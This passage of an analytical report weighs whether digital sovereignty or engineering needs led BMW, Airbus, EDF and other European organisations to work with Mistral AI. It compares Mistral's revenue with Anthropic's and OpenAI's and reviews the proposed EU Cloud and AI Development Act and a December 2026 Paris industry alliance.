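Sovereignty is a weaker explanation for the more ordinary civil work. Airbus might have given some of that work to Google or another American company if it hadn't already needed Mistral for defence. Using one partner for design, production and military products is simpler than using several, so Airbus may have given Mistral some projects whose sensitivity alone wouldn't have justified choosing it.

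### BMW's reasons

BMW has explained at some length why it wants a specialised model, but has said much less about why it wants Mistral to help build it.

Franz Decker, BMW's chief information officer, said in May that industrial data are "a key factor in translating artificial intelligence into value creation", according to Fischer's press release. In July, BMW Group said that a specialised model can do far more in its field than "regular AIs", and described the AI as a copilot for its engineers that won't replace them.

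All of this would be equally true with an American partner. The only reason BMW gives that concerns Mistral itself is Mistral's "model training capabilities", which Google, Nvidia and a number of smaller companies also have. So BMW has publicly explained why it looked for a partner, but not why it preferred Mistral.

Sovereignty could explain why BMW chose Mistral, but so could Mistral's visiting engineers, its purchase of the simulation specialist Emmi AI, its office in Munich, where BMW has its headquarters, or perhaps a good price. BMW hasn't mentioned sovereignty or any of these other factors, so there is no more reason to assume a sovereignty motive than any of the others.

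The product may also depend on Mistral's language models more than the phrase "crash simulation" suggests. Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* described a demonstration of a "Crash Intelligence" assistant, which lets engineers ask questions in ordinary language. It finds the relevant simulations, summarises them and adds context from earlier tests. Such an assistant needs both a good language model and a physics model, and Mistral offers industrial customers the two together.

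### Where BMW's crash model runs

Nobody has published where BMW trains the crash model or where its engineers will use it. Automotive Testing Technology International only repeated BMW's vague phrase "technical environments". Auffray reported that BMW "develops and integrates" the model in technical collaboration with Mistral. That suggests BMW's own staff do much of the work, but they could be doing it on rented machines.

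If BMW had insisted on running the model on its own servers or in a European cloud, that would be some evidence of a sovereignty motive. But it might also have had a more practical reason, because it is often easier to bring the model to the data than to move the data. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so sending BMW's archive over a line that carries 10 billion bits a second would take 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days at full speed.

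BMW's other purchases don't suggest a general rule against foreign suppliers. In September 2023 it chose AWS as the preferred cloud provider for its next automated driving system. In March 2025 it announced that cars it builds for China would have an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the following month it said it would add AI from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Those decisions predate the agreement with Mistral, and they concern products for drivers. BMW could use Chinese AI to answer drivers' questions in China and still refuse to share its crash data with an American company. Airbus has said that it makes a similar distinction, but BMW has not.

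### Mistral's label for its industrial customers

BMW didn't give sovereignty as a reason for choosing Mistral, but Mistral has since come close to saying it was one. In December 2026, when it introduced its own crash model, Mistral AI wrote that ten leading companies in the car, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries had chosen it that year "as their partner for Sovereign AI in engineering". It didn't name them in that sentence, but BMW is very likely one of them.

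Mistral can defend the phrase because it defines sovereignty by the customer's control, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much control BMW has. A reader who takes "sovereign" to mean free of American suppliers would infer something about BMW that BMW has never said. Because the label describes what Mistral sells, it is poor evidence of what a particular customer wanted.

The new model may make BMW's position clearer. Mistral trained it on simulations of public vehicle models, so BMW's archive doesn't seem to have gone into it. Once Mistral releases the weights, carmakers will be able to adapt the model with Mistral's help while keeping control of their data. A carmaker with enough specialists could presumably adapt it alone, if the licence allows. If BMW then keeps working with Mistral, it is most likely because it values Mistral's engineers.

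### The verdict on BMW

On the published evidence, sovereignty didn't decide BMW's choice. BMW could have mentioned it in May and again in July, after the American order against Anthropic had made the subject front-page news, but both times it wrote about data, speed and accuracy. A company that wanted to signal its independence from American suppliers would probably have mentioned sovereignty in July.

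BMW may still have had a private sovereignty motive, but showing it would take more specific evidence, such as a tender with legal criteria like those at Airbus or a clause that keeps the model off American clouds. Without such evidence, the sensible reading is that BMW chose Mistral to solve an engineering problem and that any protection from American law was at most a welcome extra.

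## Who else was persuaded, and who was not?

Mistral's sovereignty argument has worked best with the French state, companies it owns and governments with military secrets. It has also helped with some large private customers. But European companies almost certainly spend far more on American AI than on Mistral's, and BMW was using Anthropic's Claude half a year before it announced its work with Mistral.

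### Customers in and around the French state

EDF, which the French state owns, made the commitment most like Airbus's. Its agreement also runs for five years and covers nuclear power, engineering and digital sovereignty, ActuIA reported. EDF wants to speed up some of its engineering work and get help with the EPR2, the reactor design for France's next nuclear plants. Because it runs nuclear reactors, EDF has obvious reasons to worry about secrecy and continuity, so sovereignty is as credible a motive for EDF as for Airbus.

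The Caisse des Dépôts contract covers 19 organisations, including the post office, its bank and the insurer CNP Assurances, and could eventually reach 100,000 users. It is worth up to €140 million over four years. If the group spent the full amount, it would pay an average of €35 million a year, or €350 per user with 100,000 users. That annual total is 3.5 percent of the €1 billion Mistral hoped to earn in 2026, and Mistral won't get all of it because the contract went to a consortium of two IT companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter.

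The French armed forces are also Mistral customers, and the government of Luxembourg has a framework contract with the company and is now a shareholder, according to French Tech Journal.

Several other customers have a financial stake in Mistral. The public investment bank Bpifrance uses its products under the Caisse des Dépôts contract, has lent it money and owns shares in it. BNP Paribas, Mistral's first customer, also has a stake. Their orders have some value as evidence because they know the company well. But they also benefit if Mistral succeeds, so their orders are weaker evidence that the sovereignty argument persuades outsiders.

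Among private customers, the shipping company CMA CGM has been the most open about its reasons for choosing Mistral. At Mistral's summit, Saadé presented sovereignty as an advantage, though not necessarily the deciding one.

### Mistral's revenue and Anthropic's

In May, Mensch told French deputies that about 75 percent of Mistral's sales were in Europe, including about 30 percent in France. The other quarter came from the rest of the world, and that share may have grown since. In September, Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the customer base was becoming more diverse, with particular growth in Asia and North America. Those customers aren't trying to make Europe independent, but they may want a model they can run themselves or a supplier that isn't American or Chinese.

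Mensch's target in May was €1 billion of revenue for 2026. In September, Bergqvist expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by December, which is a lower figure for two reasons. At the exchange rate Reuters used, $1 billion was about €860 million. Annual recurring revenue is also what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, and a fast-growing company earns less than that over the year just ending. Either Mensch was speaking loosely or Mistral has fallen somewhat behind.

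Anthropic is much bigger. Its run-rate revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that it had reached $80 billion by the end of October. The profile also gives actual third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, from the company's stock market filing. That is about $184 million a day, or $1 billion every five and a half days.

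Most of Anthropic's $80 billion comes from outside Europe, but its European sales can be roughly compared with Mistral's. If Mistral reaches $1 billion in annual sales and still makes 75 percent of them in Europe, it will sell $750 million a year there. Anthropic would match that if Europe accounted for just under 1 percent of its total, and the true share is almost certainly much higher. In November 2025, Anthropic said in *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* that Europe, the Middle East and Africa had become its fastest-growing region, with run-rate revenue up more than ninefold in a year.

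Anthropic kept growing after the US order of June 2026. Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but such rapid growth was bound to slow at some point. These figures are worldwide, so some European customers may have left without visibly affecting them.

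### European companies that bought American AI

The Decoder's *Anthropic expands its European footprint with new offices in Paris and Munich* named four major European customers already using Claude: BMW and the software company SAP from Germany, and the drugmaker Sanofi and the medical booking service Doctolib from France.

BMW's inclusion indicates that it had no general objection to American AI. It doesn't mean that BMW gave Anthropic its crash data, since a company can use Claude to write software without giving it any car designs. BMW's agreement with Mistral added a supplier for one engineering problem, and there is no sign that Mistral replaced an American supplier.

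OpenAI also has large European customers. Eight days before Mistral's summit, Tech.eu's *AI model "capability overhang" biggest challenge facing European businesses* (2026) named the Spanish bank BBVA, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the British airline Virgin Atlantic. OpenAI said that businesses in Germany, France and the UK were among the world's top adopters of its tools. It had made similar claims in December, when Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) reported strong growth in business customers in France, Mistral's home country.

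Nicolai Skabo, who runs OpenAI's business sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Bloomberg he had seen no harm from calls to buy local products, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI says ChatGPT business subscriptions in EMEA have grown six-fold*. Most of the sixfold increase in subscriptions in the region came from Europe, and finance, retail and life sciences companies were particularly interested. A sales manager is unlikely to say otherwise, and OpenAI chooses which figures to publish. Still, its account agrees with Anthropic's, and both companies are opening offices and hiring in Europe, which they wouldn't do if the market were shrinking.

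The buyers' reasons are harder to establish than their purchases. Ashley Kramer, an OpenAI vice president, told Tech.eu that the biggest challenge for large European companies was "extracting the value" from models that improve so quickly. Kramer has a commercial interest in saying this, because OpenAI sells a solution to that problem. A customer who has it probably wants the most capable model and help using it, and Mistral's models are well behind the best American ones.

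Convenience probably matters too. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) pointed out that American companies compete on distribution as well as performance. In October, for example, OpenAI extended its partnership with Atlassian, whose software many companies use to organise their work. Employees who get OpenAI's models inside a familiar program, and the managers who renew the subscription, may never think about sovereignty.

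Smaller companies have even less reason to choose Mistral for its main sovereignty advantage, because few of them can afford to run a large model on their own processors. Most would use a remote service whichever supplier they chose. OpenAI is courting these companies, and its *The next chapter for AI in the EU* announced a training programme with the Dutch travel company Booking.com for 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses in six countries. Consultancies may also influence what their clients buy. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weak source, reported that the Milan consultancy JAKALA had introduced Claude across more than 3,000 seats.

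None of these figures shows how many companies considered a European supplier and decided against it. Some may have worried about American law but decided the better product was worth the risk, and others may not have worried about it.

### The Munich office

Mistral opened an office in Munich, BMW's home city, on 28 September 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced one there. Mistral planned to employ researchers who build models of physical processes and engineers who work directly with customers. It was already working with BMW on crash simulation and with Siemens Energy on industrial AI.

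It also formed a research partnership with the Technical University of Munich. The researchers want to combine live sensor readings from the university's wind tunnel with simulations run beforehand, so that a model can predict the airflow around a car in real time. Aerodynamics is also one of the areas BMW may move on to after crash tests.

Mistral AI's engineering argument to German industry was that specialised models could save manufacturers a lot of time, because these companies have data and knowledge accumulated over generations and some of their simulations take days. It also appealed to sovereignty, writing, "We are not coming as a software vendor," and promising models on the customer's own infrastructure, "operated under European law".

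The politicians Mistral quoted responded mainly to the second argument. Florian Herrmann, head of the Bavarian State Chancellery, said "technological sovereignty is political sovereignty". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called Mistral a powerful example of what Europe can achieve. The announcement does not quote BMW or Siemens Energy. Their projects suggest they were interested in the engineering, though they may also have liked the promise of control.

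German support for Mistral doesn't exclude American companies. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) lists its activities with European governments and partners, including data-centre projects in Germany and Norway, and work on education, start-ups and skills in countries such as Estonia, Greece and Ireland.

### Should governments buy European?

Bernhard Rohleder, the head of the German industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that AI companies need "less regulation and a government that acts as an anchor customer". An anchor customer buys early and buys enough for a supplier to plan around its orders. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also wants more demand for European products from local businesses and institutions. Its other requirements are more investment capital, a less fragmented single market, and more data centres, energy and chips.

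Lennart Kuhn of DFKI thought it didn't matter much whether Mistral could overtake its American rivals in the short term, and expected a European provider to be able to compete on "data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure". This is a reasonable view, but two of these advantages are easier to copy than Kuhn implies. Any supplier can comply with European rules, and a customer can control its infrastructure with a Chinese or American open-weight model. FrenchWeb similarly wrote that, because of Chinese competitors, openness was no longer enough to set Mistral apart.

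Mensch has called for "buy European" rules. Mistral would benefit from them directly, but the economic argument for them is serious. He told the French deputies that a company with neither volume nor margin has "no chance of reaching scale". Training a model costs roughly the same whether a hundred companies use it or a hundred thousand. In 2026, Mistral planned to spend €1 billion on research and development, as much as its revenue target for the year. If it sold five times as much, the same research would cost a fifth of its revenue. Guaranteed public orders could therefore help a European company survive long enough to compete without them.

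Governments may also value keeping a European supplier in business, a benefit that individual buyers ignore. When a bank buys from Mistral, it helps sustain a supplier that other companies could turn to if Washington cut off an American model. No one pays the bank for this, so it has too little reason to do it. Public purchasing rules can spread the cost across everyone.

The costs could be considerable, though. A 10 percent premium on the full Caisse des Dépôts contract, paid to keep a European supplier in business, would be €14 million. If each of 100,000 employees lost an hour a year to a weaker assistant, at €40 an hour, the lost time would be worth another €16 million over four years. Companies with guaranteed customers also have less reason to improve, and other countries could respond with preferences of their own, which would hurt a company that makes a quarter of its sales outside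 Europe.

A lack of competition would be a particular problem in AI. Techzine observed that no European company other than Mistral provides models, infrastructure, computing power and applications together. If a government insisted on buying all four from one European company, Mistral could be the only bidder and could charge a high price. It would be safer to buy the layers separately, so that Mistral had to compete with Scaleway or OVHcloud for at least some of the work.

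A preference for European suppliers makes most sense in defence, nuclear power and other essential services, where buyers also need protection from a foreign cut-off. The case is much weaker for ordinary office software licences, because a short interruption would do little harm and employees would have to use the worse product every day.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules on 3 June 2026, six days after Mistral's summit and nine days before the US order to Anthropic. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal addresses the EU's lack of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI computing. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

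The proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* would speed up data centre construction and set sovereignty rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy, according to the legislation tracker BILL (2026). The rules define four assurance levels and combine them with risk assessments. They wouldn't tell BMW or Airbus which AI to use in their own businesses, though they might affect what Airbus's government customers ask for.

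The proposal isn't law and needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. On 18 November, the Parliament's researchers still listed it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that EU lawmakers were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

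Most critics who call the proposal discriminatory come from outside the EU. Peters (2026) gave the response of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, published the day the Commission presented the proposal. *EU* (2026), by the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, counted four measures in the proposal as "likely harmful", including an incentive to use local content. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) went further, saying the CLOUD Act makes it impossible for any American provider to legally meet the standards. That may be true of the strictest levels, but the article's headline limits the effect to sensitive government work.

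Some European critics have the opposite worry. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned that the law would increase dependence on American technology because most independent European providers can't meet its conditions. Lauwereys (2026), in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, also reported the Commission's answer that sovereignty depends on a service's technology, not the provider's nationality.

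Irion and Zuzanna Warso concluded in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, that the law would probably preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission describes dependence as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as a question of information security. They also object to a legal threshold, a contribution to "the preservation of public order", that would effectively exclude some public-sector activities.

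Both complaints could be right, even though they seem contradictory. Suppose the strictest level shuts out AWS and a small French provider that relies on American software, while the lowest level is open to everyone. AWS would then have grounds to complain of discrimination. But if public bodies bought mostly at the lowest level, AWS would keep most of its business and the French provider would gain very little. The law's effect depends on how much public spending falls under each level, which the negotiators can still change.

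The proposal also doesn't fit Mensch's strategy particularly well. He told the deputies that Europe can't rebuild its cloud industry by competing in basic, low-margin services, and should start with AI and "work down". Purchasing rules for cloud services could protect the least profitable part of the business. They would help Mistral more if public bodies applied them to the AI models that run in the cloud as well as to the servers.

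### The Paris alliance of December 2026

Eight European companies promised to work together on AI at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists them as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. All except BMW had formed the European Tech Creators coalition in May.

Several of the projects extend work that Airbus and BMW had begun with Mistral:

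- BMW will work with Mistral and Siemens on AI models that help engineers design cars, test them and simulate their safety.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI in work on a new generation of low-emission aircraft.
- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots.

The last project addresses the weakest layer of Europe's AI stack, though a design centre doesn't manufacture chips.

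The French presidency said the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economic output by 2030 to 2035. That would be nearly 1 percent of the EU's current output, which is a lot to expect from projects that are mostly still promises. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects, together worth just over €3 billion. The Commission is also working on a fund that could invest in AI, chip and space companies.

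At the meeting, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where the risks of dependency were greatest. By taking part, BMW associated itself with that aim much more closely than it had in May. This suggests that BMW now sees some value in a European AI industry, but the meeting took place six months after the crash simulation agreement and can't show why BMW signed it.

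Joining the alliance also didn't require BMW, SAP or Airbus to give up their American suppliers.
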